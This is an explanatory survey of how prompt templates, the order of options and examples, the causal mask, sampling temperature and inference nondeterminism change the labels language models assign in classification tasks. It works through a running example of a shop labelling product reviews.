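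Whether a model answers correctly can still depend on the prompt template when human marking largely removes scoring errors. For each benchmark, Hua and colleagues had people mark one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all correct or all incorrect, while the other 27% had a mix of both. The share with consistent results was 88% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and 52% on GPQA Diamond.

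This figure covers 12 templates, so it overstates the effect of a single rewording. If one template in 12 gives a different result on a question, two templates picked at random disagree on it one time in six. If the templates split evenly, they disagree 36 times in 66. Switching between two random templates would therefore change correctness on between 4.5% and 15% of the questions. Average accuracy can easily move by only half a point when this many results change.

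These figures also count two different wrong answers as agreement. If the model labels the shop's mixed review "positive" under one prompt and "negative" under another, both labels are wrong, so the result counts as stable, even though only the "negative" label leads to a phone call.

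## How left-to-right reading and the order of options affect the label

Careful scoring removes much of the instability, but some of the rest could come from the architecture. A decoder-only model reads from left to right, so it processes whichever comes first, the review or the options, without information from the other.

### The causal mask

In each layer, attention gives token $i$ a new vector that mixes the vectors of other tokens. The model computes a relevance score $s_{ij}$ for each pair of tokens and turns the scores into mixing weights:

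$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}} \ \text{ for } j \le i, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = 0 \ \text{ for } j > i$$

The causal mask, the second part of this rule, gives every later token a weight of zero. Every layer applies the mask, so the vector at position $i$ depends only on the first $i$ tokens. An encoder uses the same formula without the mask, so it sums over all the tokens.

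Suppose the shop puts the options first: "Options: positive, negative, mixed. Review: The battery lasts two days, but the screen scratched within a week. Label:". The vector at "mixed" depends only on the words up to that point, so it is identical for every review. The vectors in the review can depend on the options, so the vector at "but" may reflect that "mixed" is a possible answer.

If the review comes first, the vector at "scratched" is the same whether the shop then asks about sentiment or delivery times. The vector at "mixed" can now use information about both the battery and the screen.

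| Vectors at | Options first | Review first | Full attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| The options | Cannot use the review | Can use the review | Can use the review |
| The review | Can use the options | Cannot use the options | Can use the options |
| The final position | Can use both | Can use both | Can use both |

The final position can attend to the whole prompt in either order. But it has to match the review to the options using vectors that the model computed before it had processed both. Only the last few tokens ("Label" and the colon) come after both parts and can do this matching. In an encoder, every token can attend to both parts and help match them from the first layer. Swapping the review and the options changes the position numbers of an encoder's tokens, but not which tokens can attend to each other.

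### Putting the options before the text

Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, measured how much this asymmetry lowers accuracy on reading-comprehension questions with four options. They put the passage either before or after the question and options. The table gives mean accuracy over four benchmarks.

| Model | Direction of reading | Passage first | Options first | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
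| 21 decoder-only models, 0.5 to 9 billion parameters | Left to right | 69.3% | 54.5% | 14.7 |
| FalconMamba 7B, instruction-tuned | Left to right, without attention | 74.0% | 55.2% | 18.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Left to right | 87.4% | 75.5% | 11.8 |
| Flan-T5 XL | Both directions, then a decoder writes the answer | 77.4% | 76.0% | 1.4 |
| Dream 7B, instruction-tuned | Both directions within a block | 79.6% | 78.1% | 1.5 |
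| Six BERT-type encoders | Both directions | 21.7% | 21.7% | 0.0 |

The encoders' zero gap is uninformative because they scored no better than the 25% expected from guessing. Flan-T5 and Dream are better evidence because they answer most questions correctly and lose little accuracy when the options come first. FalconMamba has no attention, which suggests that the cause is left-to-right reading in general.

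Ok and Lee also tested two other explanations. Five examples of the options-first format raised accuracy by only 3.1 points, which suggests that unfamiliarity with the format alone doesn't explain the problem. The models reproduced 94.7% of the options exactly, so they had probably not lost that information while processing the passage.

Two interventions support the explanation based on the causal mask. Copying the options' internal vectors from a passage-first run into an options-first run raised accuracy by 6.0 points. Repeating the options after the passage raised it by 8.2 points. In a third test, blocking the options from attending to the passage in passage-first prompts lowered accuracy to 42.5%. This is well below the 54.5% for ordinary options-first prompts, so the blocking must have disrupted the models in other ways too.

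The gap was 6 to 7 points on the two benchmarks with short passages and 21 to 25 points on the two with longer ones. The shop should expect a smaller loss, because a product review is closer in length to the short passages and a familiar label such as "negative" probably needs less interpretation than a full-sentence answer. Step-by-step reasoning also helps, because the model writes its reasoning after the whole prompt and can draw on all of it. With such reasoning, Gemini 3 Flash's gap shrank to 2.0 points.

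### Why early or late positions can matter more

The mask can also give some positions more influence than others. Suppose three tokens attend equally to every token they can reach. After one layer, the second token's vector is an equal mix of the first two tokens, and the third token's vector is an equal mix of all three. In the next layer, the third token mixes these vectors, so the first token counts both directly and through the second.

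| Layers | Share of token 1 | Share of token 2 | Share of token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved that the first token's share of the influence approaches 1 as layers are added, whatever the text means. A mask that lets each token attend only to a window of recent tokens slows this process but does not stop it. If the first $K$ tokens form a prefix that all tokens can attend to, the influence concentrates on those $K$ tokens instead of on the first alone.

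Position encodings, which mark where each token stands, can counteract the bias towards early tokens. One kind subtracts a penalty that grows with distance, so that $s_{ij}$ becomes $s_{ij} - m(i-j)$ for some positive number $m$. This favours nearby tokens, which for the final position are the last ones in the prompt. Wu and colleagues describe a trade-off between this preference for nearby tokens within each layer and the growing weight of early tokens across layers.

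The proof covers a simplified network that consists only of attention. Real models also carry each token's own vector forward from layer to layer, which slows the drift towards the first token. More importantly, the first option's tokens could strongly influence the final vector and still make the model less likely to choose that option. The theory therefore shows how order can matter, but not which option a given model will favour.

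### Early measurements of option order and option letters

In *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023) used the correct answers to search for the option orders that gave GPT-4 and its predecessor InstructGPT their highest and lowest scores. On CSQA, a set of common-sense questions, GPT-4 scored 84.3% with the original order. Reordering the options could lower this to 71.7% or raise it to 94.6%. On abstract algebra, the range was 27% to 80%.

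These ranges are far wider than the change in score from one random reshuffle. For the lowest score, a question counts as wrong if any order of the options could lead the model to a wrong answer. For the highest, it counts as right if any order could lead to the right answer. The difference between the two scores is roughly the share of questions whose result depends on the order.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka attribute the changes to a position preference that takes effect when the model is unsure between its top two options. Benchmarks on which the models made more errors had wider ranges, and over 60% of the questions that were unstable for GPT-4 were also unstable for InstructGPT. With five options, GPT-4 was most likely to choose its preferred answer when that answer came first and the runner-up last, while InstructGPT was most likely to do so when the two were swapped.

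In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) examined 20 models and moved every correct answer to the same letter. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, Llama-30B scored 68.2% when the answer was always A and 41.2% when it was always D. GPT-3.5 did best with C (74.2%) and worst with D (60.9%).

A bias toward "A" could come from the letter or from the first position. To separate the two, Zheng and colleagues shuffled the letters, so that the first option might be labelled C, and in another test removed them. They measured bias as the standard deviation of recall across the options. For GPT-3.5 on MMLU, this was 5.5 points with the letters in their usual order, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 without letters. They conclude that most of the bias comes from the letters, and that the position bias is weaker and varies irregularly between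 models and tasks.

Removing the letters also changed how the answer was read, because GPT-3.5 then had to write out the whole option. Some of the improvement could come from this change. Removing the letters usually lowered accuracy too, so Zheng and colleagues do not recommend it.

Instead, they proposed PriDe, a method that estimates the preference for each letter and divides it out. It assumes that the observed probability of a letter is proportional to a fixed preference for that letter times the model's belief in the option next to it. The method rotates the options so that each one appears once beside each letter, then averages the logarithms:

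$$P_{\text{prior}}(d_i) \propto \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{r=1}^{n} \log P_{\text{obs}}(d_i \mid r)\right), \qquad P_{\text{corrected}}(o_i) \propto \frac{P_{\text{obs}}(d_i)}{P_{\text{prior}}(d_i)}$$

Here $d_i$ is a letter, $o_i$ is the option beside it in the original order, $n$ is the number of options and $r$ is the rotation. Every option contributes once to every letter's average, so the options' effects cancel out and only the preference for the letter remains.

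Suppose the shop offers "A. negative" and "B. mixed", and the model gives A 0.7 and B 0.3. With the options swapped, it gives A 0.6 and B 0.4. It answers A both times, so the label changes from "negative" to "mixed". The model's estimated preference for each letter is the geometric mean of that letter's two probabilities, 0.65 for A and 0.35 for B. Dividing each probability by its letter's mean, then rescaling so the results sum to 1, gives "negative" a probability of 0.55 in both orders.

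PriDe runs the rotations on only a small sample of texts and applies the average preference from that sample to the rest. With four options and a 5% sample, this takes an average of 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 = 1.15 model calls per text. Dividing by the preference is the same operation as in calibration with an empty input, but PriDe estimates the preference from real questions.

### Newer models

Strong models now hardly react to the order of the options on questions they answer almost perfectly. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) shuffled the options of 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test. GPT-5 scored 98.8% before the shuffle and 98.7% after it, and five of its answers changed between right and wrong. For the leading models, 0.5% to 6.2% of answers changed in this way, compared with 25% to 30% for small models.

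The paper attributes the changes in the small models' answers to randomness, because as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. But a position preference would produce the same balance, since shuffling moves correct answers into a favoured position about as often as out of it. Running the same prompt twice would help distinguish the two causes.

*Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) includes such a baseline in a task closer to the shop's. Ten models rated 200 film reviews from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive), with 25 labelled examples in the prompt. The researchers then reversed the numbering throughout, so that 1 meant "very positive", and converted the answers back to the original scale. In separate tests, they reordered the examples or moved some or all of them after the review. For five of the models, the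 table shows the share of reviews whose label changed.

| Model | Same prompt run twice | Numbering reversed | Examples reordered | Examples moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5.0% | 10.0% | 18.0% | 32.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 10.5% | 18.0% | 61.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.5% | 13.0% | 10.0% | 13.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 16.0% | 21.0% | 30.5% | 34.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 6.0% | 18.5% | 33.0% | 39.4% |

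The first two columns of results come from runs with random sampling, and the last two from runs that always took the most probable token. In six of the ten models, reversing the numbering changed significantly more labels than repeating the prompt did. In the other four, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, the difference could be due to chance. Some of the changes may also be unrelated to order, because a scale on which 1 is the best rating is unconventional.

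When Wang and colleagues compared remedies on the open model Qwen3-8B, PriDe raised the share of labels that changed under reversed numbering by 0.7 percentage points. PriDe removes only a fixed preference for certain numbers, so such a preference was probably not the main cause of the label changes.

When a question has no clearly correct answer, even recent models can strongly favor one position. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) asked models to choose between policies listed in random order. On two-option questions about arms control, a GPT model chose the second option 61.8% of the time, Claude 54.7% and Gemini 49.9%. In another set of two-option questions, all three chose each position about equally often.

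However, uncertainty alone does not make a model prefer one position. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) gave models the answer options from legal exam questions without the questions. GPT-5.6 still chose the four positions almost equally often, unlike Claude Sonnet.

Averages can hide these effects. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) rotated three options, one of which was "unknown", in a test of social bias. Using one fixed order instead of all three changed the overall rate of "unknown" answers by only 0.21 points. But on 7.8% of the questions, the model switched between "unknown" and a substantive answer depending on the order of the options.

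The order of options also affects people, though apparently less than it affects models. In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) gave annotators and five open models the same instructions for tasks such as rating offensiveness. Reversing the order of the labels shifted the models' answers more than the annotators'.

### The order of labelled examples

The mask also makes the order of few-shot examples matter. Each example's vectors can draw on earlier examples but not later ones, so reordering the same examples changes their vectors. The GPT-3 results on film reviews showed how large this effect once was. Lu and colleagues (2022) confirmed that order can change accuracy greatly, but Ok and Lee note that this work gives little insight into why some orders are better.

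The table of film-review results shows that the effect persists in newer models. A review counts as changed if any of the tested orders changed its label, so a single reordering would change fewer labels. Moving the examples can do more harm, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell by 26 points when they came after the review. In that position, the causal mask prevents the review's tokens from using the examples, but the mask alone cannot explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro was much less affected.

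### Remedies and their costs

The remedy that takes the least compute is to put the review before the options. The standard way to correct for a model's bias toward some options over others is to run the prompt once for each rotation of the options and average each option's probability over the runs. This takes $n$ calls for $n$ options, while using every possible order takes $n!$, or 24 calls for four options.

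If a model returns only text, the shop can instead ask the question with the options in different orders and take a majority vote. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, argues that varying the order is the only workable remedy in this case. In experiments by Zheng and colleagues, telling GPT-3.5 that the options were in random order did not reduce its bias.

Repeating the entire prompt works around the mask, because the second copy can draw on all of the first. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) tested this on seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the models answered without reasoning, repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 comparisons and never significantly reduced it. The gains were larger when the options came before the question, as expected if the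 mask is responsible. Adding full stops to make the prompt equally long did not help.

When the models reasoned step by step, repetition helped in 5 of 28 comparisons and hurt in one. Leviathan and colleagues point out that reasoning often begins by restating the request. *Asking Again and Again* (2024) found that repeating only the question had no effect on accuracy. These experiments measured accuracy, so they do not show whether repetition makes labels more stable when the order of the options changes.

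A more fundamental remedy is to change the model's attention. *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (2024) modifies an existing model at run time so that the options can't attend to one another and each starts from the same position number. The computation then has no record of which option came first, so the output is exactly the same in every order. *Set-LLM* (2025) proves the same property for a similar design.

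The change makes the model work under slightly different conditions from those it was trained in, which may reduce quality. An option such as "none of the above" also lacks the context of the other options until later tokens combine them.

| Remedy | Cost | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Text before options | None | Leaves preferences among the options |
| Rotating $n$ options and averaging | $n$ calls per text | Keeps errors that occur in every order |
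| PriDe | About 1.15 calls per text with four options | Needs probabilities and assumes a fixed preference |
| Repeating the prompt | Twice the input; slower for some very long prompts | Little benefit with reasoning |
| Order-invariant attention | Changes to the model's code, possibly lower quality | Not possible for users of closed models |

### Order effects without a causal mask

If the mask were the only cause of order effects, models with full attention would not have them. *Maya a1* (Khan and L, 2026) tested this with Laya, an open decision model built on the encoder ModernBERT. Laya places a marker before each option, reads the options and the text in both directions, and computes a score for each option from the vector at its marker.

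They put 951 questions to Laya with the options in several orders. Its answer changed at least once for 25.8% of the questions, or 19.7% if only those in English count. Accuracy was 77.1% when the correct option came first and 67.0% when it came last. For comparison, they ran a decoder-only model, Gemma 4 31B, on three of the English question sets:

| Questions | Options | Changed in Gemma 4 31B | Changed in Laya |
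|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 3 | 0.9% | 1.9% |
| Hardware faults | 5 | 2.4% | 31.7% |
| Support tickets | 3 | 0.0% | 5.2% |

The model with the mask was more stable on all three. This shows that full attention does not guarantee stability, but not that it causes instability, because the model with the mask is also about 70 times larger and more accurate on these questions.

In another test, all 12 options had the same description. Laya gave the most favoured position an average probability of 18% and the least favoured 4%, while a model unaffected by position would give each about 8%. This difference can only come from the position encoding, because the layers Laya adds on top of the encoder contain no information about order. According to Laya's documentation, training always presents options in the order listed, so the model can learn to favour certain positions.

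Further training on 2,818 questions with shuffled options reduced the share of changed answers to 7.2%. Training on the same questions without shuffling reduced it to 11.4%, so most of the improvement came from training on the task. The benefit of shuffling is uncertain because the results overlapped across several training runs, ranging from 7.2% to 9.6% with shuffling and from 8.6% to 13.8% without it.

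When Khan and L also stopped the options from attending to one another and gave them the same starting position, only 0.5% of answers changed, and accuracy stayed about the same. Voting over several orders with the original Laya took about four times the computation and raised accuracy by only 0.6 points, because most of its errors were the same in every order.

The causal mask can therefore explain why decoder-only models lose accuracy when the options come before the text, but not why GPT-3.5 favoured C or why Laya favours certain positions. Flan-T5 and Dream largely avoid this loss of accuracy. Any model that can distinguish positions or letters can learn such preferences in training, whichever direction it reads in.

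## How often the label changes when a prompt is repeated or reworded

A new wording matters only if it changes more labels than running the same prompt again would. Random sampling of tokens and rounding errors in the model's arithmetic can both change the label even when the prompt stays the same.

### Sampling temperature

A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of tokens is. The software divides each token's score $s_v$ by the temperature $T$ before it applies softmax:

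$$p_T(v) = \frac{e^{s_v/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures give the most probable token a larger share of the probability, and at zero the software always picks that token. In theory the output should then be the same every time, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) points out.

At higher temperatures, the chance that two runs agree is the sum of the squared label probabilities. For the battery review, the probabilities were 0.41 for "Negative", 0.33 for "Mixed" and 0.04 for "Positive". Among replies that begin with one of these words, the probabilities are 0.53, 0.42 and 0.05, so two runs agree 46% of the time. Halving the temperature to 0.5 raises this only to 52%. For a clearer review with probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, the same change raises agreement from 67% to 93%. A moderately low temperature therefore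 improves agreement only slightly when the top two labels are nearly tied.

GPT-4o's scores for a real restaurant review had a similar spread. Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2025), in *An Overview of Model Uncertainty and Variability in LLM-Based Sentiment Analysis*, asked the model 100 times to score the review from 0 (entirely negative) to 1 (entirely positive). The reviewer had praised the food and complained about the noise. The scores ran from 0.3 to 0.6, with 63 at 0.4 and 18 at 0.5. Two runs picked at random would give the same score 43% of the time. If scores below 0.5 counted as negative, 77 runs would label the review negative and 23 would not.

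Users can't always lower the temperature. For example, they can't set it for GPT-5, according to *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025).

### Rounding errors at temperature zero

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. A language model computes a huge number of sums for every token, and a different order of addition can slightly change the final scores.

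Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, attribute the changing order of additions to the timing of parallel processes on the graphics chip. Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab (2025), in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, dispute this. They repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one chip and got exactly the same result each time. They blame batching, in which a server processes requests from several users together to save time. The batch size changes with the load on the server and affects how the software splits up its sums, so a user can send the same prompt twice and get slightly different scores.

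They then asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, and it produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the researchers replaced the model's operations with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. These versions are slower, and a test workload took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a program for running open models, adopted the same approach. Customers of a closed model depend on the provider to do this.

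Rounding errors have far fewer chances to change a one-word label than a 1,000-token answer. But if the model writes out its reasoning before giving the label, an early difference can grow. Yuan and colleagues ran four models on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size, always taking the most probable token. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9 points across the 12 setups. For the two models without long reasoning, the standard deviation was below 2 points. Computing with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones removed nearly all of the variation.

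### Why nearly tied labels change first

At temperature zero, rounding changes the label only if it reverses the order of the top two scores. The distance between these scores follows from the probabilities of the two labels:

$$s_1 - s_2 = \ln\frac{p_1}{p_2}$$

For the battery review, the difference between the log probabilities of the top two labels is ln(0.41/0.33), or 0.22. For a review with a probability of 0.98 for "positive" and 0.01 for the next label, the difference is 4.6, so reversing the order of the labels would take a shift about 20 times as large.

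Yuan and colleagues give an example of such a reversal. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run, after the same text, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Rounding had therefore shifted the distance between the two words' log-probabilities by about 0.125. A shift of that size would not change the label of the battery review, but one twice as large could.

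In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran the same questions alongside different sets of other requests on four open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters and compared the token probabilities. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 varied much less. Softmax produces this pattern because, with two labels, a small change $\delta$ in the difference between their scores changes a probability $p$ by about $p(1-p)\delta$. That is $0.25\delta$ at $p = 0.5$ and $0.01\delta$ at $p = 0.99$.

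The variation was similar in all four models. Fu and colleagues infer that models differ in stability mainly because they differ in how often their probabilities are close to 0 or 1 and in how long their answers are. They suggest that a single run may be enough to estimate the risk that the label will change, because its probabilities show where the top options were nearly tied. The same reasoning applies to rewording, which usually changes the scores more than rounding does.

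### Measured repeat agreement

When a prompt is repeated at temperature zero, usually more than 90% of the labels stay the same, but not all. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a study with a pilot in astronomy, a language model gave each item one of four outcome labels and one of five premise labels. Two repetitions of the same prompt agreed on 96.7% and 93.3% of the outcome labels, and on 95.6% and 94.4% of the premise labels.

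*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured how often two small OpenAI models changed their verdict when they assessed the same answers repeatedly. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. At temperature 0, all of GPT-4.1-mini's changes were on 7 of the 29 questions, where the rate averaged about 33% if every question counts equally. A model with an overall rate of 8% can therefore be completely stable on most texts and close to guessing on a few.

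Agreement between runs is lower when the model samples its output and when the labels are harder to assign. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025) had GPT-4 and GPT-4o label habits of biased thinking in texts, five times each. Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two runs, fell from 0.78 at a temperature of 0.5 to between 0.71 and 0.73 at 0.7 for GPT-4, and from about 0.63 to 0.53 for GPT-4o. A text could receive several labels, which leaves more room for disagreement.

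How often labels appear to change also depends on the number of runs. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024) introduced the total agreement rate, the share of items on which all runs give the same answer. If a review gets one label in 95% of runs and another in 5%, two runs agree on it 90.5% of the time, but ten runs all agree only about 60% of the time.

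Atil and colleagues ran five models ten times on eight tasks, with settings that should have made the output deterministic. Accuracy differed by up to 15% between runs. These models are now old, and the 2026 results suggest smaller differences, although the tasks aren't the same.

### Sensitivity and consistency

Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, proposed two measures of how rewording affects labels. Both start from the average probability of each label over $Q$ phrasings with the same meaning, $\rho_1$ to $\rho_Q$:

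$$\bar{p}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{i=1}^{Q} p(y \mid x, \rho_i)$$

Sensitivity is the entropy of this average, divided by its largest possible value for $K$ classes:

$$S(x) = -\frac{1}{\ln K}\sum_{y} \bar{p}(y \mid x)\,\ln \bar{p}(y \mid x)$$

One measure of how much the label varies across phrasings is 0 if every phrasing gives the same label with certainty and 1 if the labels spread evenly over all classes. Computing it doesn't require the correct label.

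Suppose the shop tries five phrasings on the battery review, and three return "negative" and two return "mixed". The average is 0.6 for negative, 0.4 for mixed and 0 for positive. The entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) = 0.673, and dividing by ln 3 gives a sensitivity of 0.61. Of the ten pairs of phrasings, four agree (three on "negative" and one on "mixed"), so the rewording agreement for this review is 40%. If only one phrasing had disagreed, the sensitivity would still be 0.46, and the agreement would be 60%.

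Consistency compares two texts, $x$ and $x'$, that have the same correct label:

$$\text{Consistency}(x, x') = 1 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{y}\left|\bar{p}(y \mid x) - \bar{p}(y \mid x')\right|$$

If another mixed review gets "mixed" from four phrasings and "positive" from one, its label shares differ from the first review's by 0.6 for negative, 0.4 for mixed and 0.2 for positive. Half the sum of these differences is 0.6, so the consistency of the two reviews is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Errica and colleagues use consistency to look for the reason labels change. The prompt probably needs work if rewording changes labels in the same way across a whole class, but the problem may be in the model if rewording affects each text differently.

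Language models wrote 30 phrasings of each task description, with instructions to change the length or add unnecessary words but keep the meaning. The prompts listed the classes, and some versions added a description or an example of each class. The temperature was zero. The table gives the average sensitivity of two open models.

| Task | Classes | Llama 3 70B: list only | Llama 3 70B: descriptions | Llama 3 70B: examples | Mixtral 8x7B: list only | Mixtral 8x7B: descriptions | Mixtral 8x7B: examples |
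|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of question (TREC) | 6 | 0.127 | 0.141 | 0.095 | 0.223 | 0.182 | 0.166 |
| Entailment (CB) | 3 | 0.018 | 0.016 | 0.014 | 0.203 | 0.013 | 0.017 |
| Entailment (RTE) | 2 | 0.157 | 0.213 | 0.048 | 0.195 | 0.176 | 0.046 |
| Topic (DBPedia) | 14 | 0.018 | 0.058 | 0.030 | 0.053 | 0.054 | 0.069 |
| Scientific field (WoS) | 7 | 0.043 | 0.034 | 0.030 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.142 |

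An average doesn't show how the changes are distributed across questions. Llama 3's 0.127 on TREC could mean that the labels for about a third of the questions split evenly between two classes and the rest never changed, or that nearly every question got a different label on one or two of its 30 phrasings.

Adding information to the prompt did not always help. One example per class greatly reduced sensitivity on RTE, but class descriptions made Llama 3 more sensitive on DBPedia and lowered its F1 score from 0.95 to 0.74. Low sensitivity does not guarantee correct labels. Rewording the prompt hardly changed Llama 3's labels on WoS, but its F1 score there was only about 0.6.

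### Large effects in older models

Earlier studies of rewording found much larger changes in accuracy. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) changed only the formatting of few-shot prompts. The accuracy of the open model LLaMA-2-13B differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats. Larger models, more examples and instruction tuning did not eliminate this sensitivity. A format that worked well for one model did not reliably work well for another, so comparing models on one fixed format can mislead.

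The 76-point figure is a maximum over several tasks and formats, so it is a poor guide to the effect of a typical rewording. Hua and colleagues attribute much of the prompt sensitivity reported in this literature to crude scoring.

In *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023) compared instructions that models had seen during instruction tuning with new ones that 36 graduate students wrote for more than 80 tasks. They report that the new instructions lowered accuracy by more than five points on average, although the overall losses they list for five models range from 2.2 to 5.6 points.

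Accuracy fell most on classification into several categories. On these tasks, the new instructions cut the accuracy of Alpaca-7B, a decoder-only model, from 32.1% to 16.4%. No model lost more than 2.2 points on MMLU, probably because the students' instructions for exam questions resembled those used in training. Flan-T5 with 11 billion parameters did better with a familiar instruction for the wrong task than with a correct but unfamiliar one.

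Sun and colleagues also tested Flan-T5 models from 80 million to 11 billion parameters, and larger models did not lose less performance when prompts were reworded. Since Flan-T5 processes its input in both directions, left-to-right processing cannot be the only cause of this sensitivity to wording.

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) found in *State of What Art?* that paraphrasing the instructions changed both models' scores and their ranking. They recommend testing each model with many versions of the instructions, then comparing average scores if the goal is a robust model, or each model's score on its best prompt if the goal is a particular product.

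### Full instructions in newer models

In *Much Ado about Prompting*, Çelebi and Penczynski (2026) argue that such results come from vague prompts, small models or both. They tested GPT 5.4, the smaller GPT 5.4-nano, and two open Qwen 3.5 models with 397 billion and 9 billion parameters. They sent these models about 703,000 requests in March and April 2026, using temperature zero in the main experiments.

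The texts were messages that people wrote while playing games in economics experiments. In one task, the models classified 1,494 statements as promises or empty talk. In the other two, they judged how many steps ahead a player was thinking, using 493 messages from a voting game and 851 from coordination games. The researchers converted the codebooks (written instructions for human annotators) into prompts and compared these with minimal prompts, which gave about one line on the categories and no background.

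The researchers varied the prompt's presentation at both levels of detail. Formatting tests compared headings and bullet points with four plainer layouts. Framing tests added a sentence about the task, a role such as "behavioral economist", or both. Testing these seven variations on three datasets gave 21 comparisons per model at each level. The table shows accuracy with the full codebook and its worked examples, followed by the number of comparisons without worked examples in which presentation significantly changed accuracy.

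| Model | Promises | Voting game | Coordination games | Significant effects, minimal prompts | Significant effects, full codebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 88.2% | 84.0% | 81.7% | 7 of 21 | 4 of 21 |
| GPT 5.4-nano | 72.0% | 78.3% | 70.7% | 6 of 21 | 1 of 21 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 86.7% | 83.6% | 77.8% | 7 of 21 | 0 of 21 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 78.5% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 10 of 21 | 1 of 21 |

In Çelebi and Penczynski's study, only GPT 5.4 reached 82% to 88% agreement with the annotators on every task. They give this range as their main result and in places attribute it to all four models.

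The counts only partly support the researchers' other conclusion, that presentation had no significant effect on GPT 5.4 while the Qwen models were somewhat brittle. Qwen 3.5 9B was the most affected by presentation when the prompt was minimal. With the full codebook, however, GPT 5.4 showed four significant effects, more than either Qwen model. Three of these were gains of 2.8 to 3.6 points after the researchers added the sentence about the task. That sentence names the type of game, so it arguably changes the prompt's information as well as its presentation.

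The counts support the claim about detail more strongly, since all four models had fewer significant effects with the full codebook. The effects also varied in direction, so a user can't rely on a particular layout or role to improve results. With minimal prompts, framing significantly improved the small Qwen model's accuracy in four comparisons and never significantly reduced it, but it significantly reduced the large Qwen model's accuracy in four and improved it in one.

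Rewording the prompts by translating them into Turkish or German and back into English changed accuracy by less than one point in every model when the prompts had no worked examples. With examples, rewording occasionally affected the smaller models' accuracy, again in no consistent direction. Adding more explanation, irrelevant text or the annotators' payment instructions made no significant difference to GPT 5.4.

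The prompt's content affected accuracy far more than its formatting. In the voting game, GPT 5.4 scored 47.4% with the minimal prompt and 81.3% with the full codebook. Asking it to reason for longer did not make up for missing definitions, and lowered its accuracy with the minimal prompt by 11.5 points. When the model classified promises, a familiar idea, the full instructions added only one point, but 21 worked examples added another 14. The smaller models sometimes did better with a shortened background than with the full version.

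Çelebi and Penczynski suggest that a prompt is probably well specified if its labels stay the same when it is reworded. This seems useful as a warning that a prompt may be missing something when its labels change. But stable labels can still be wrong, as Llama 3's results on scientific fields show.

They describe their material as a best case because the players wrote within fixed rules and the codebooks were unusually precise. Tweets or interviews vary more, and many social science codebooks are closer to the minimal prompts.

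### Limits of scoring only agreed texts

The Çelebi and Penczynski experiment included only texts on which both human annotators agreed. Excluding disputed texts makes sense for measuring accuracy, because they have no clear correct label, but a measurement of stability then misses many of the texts whose labels are most likely to change.

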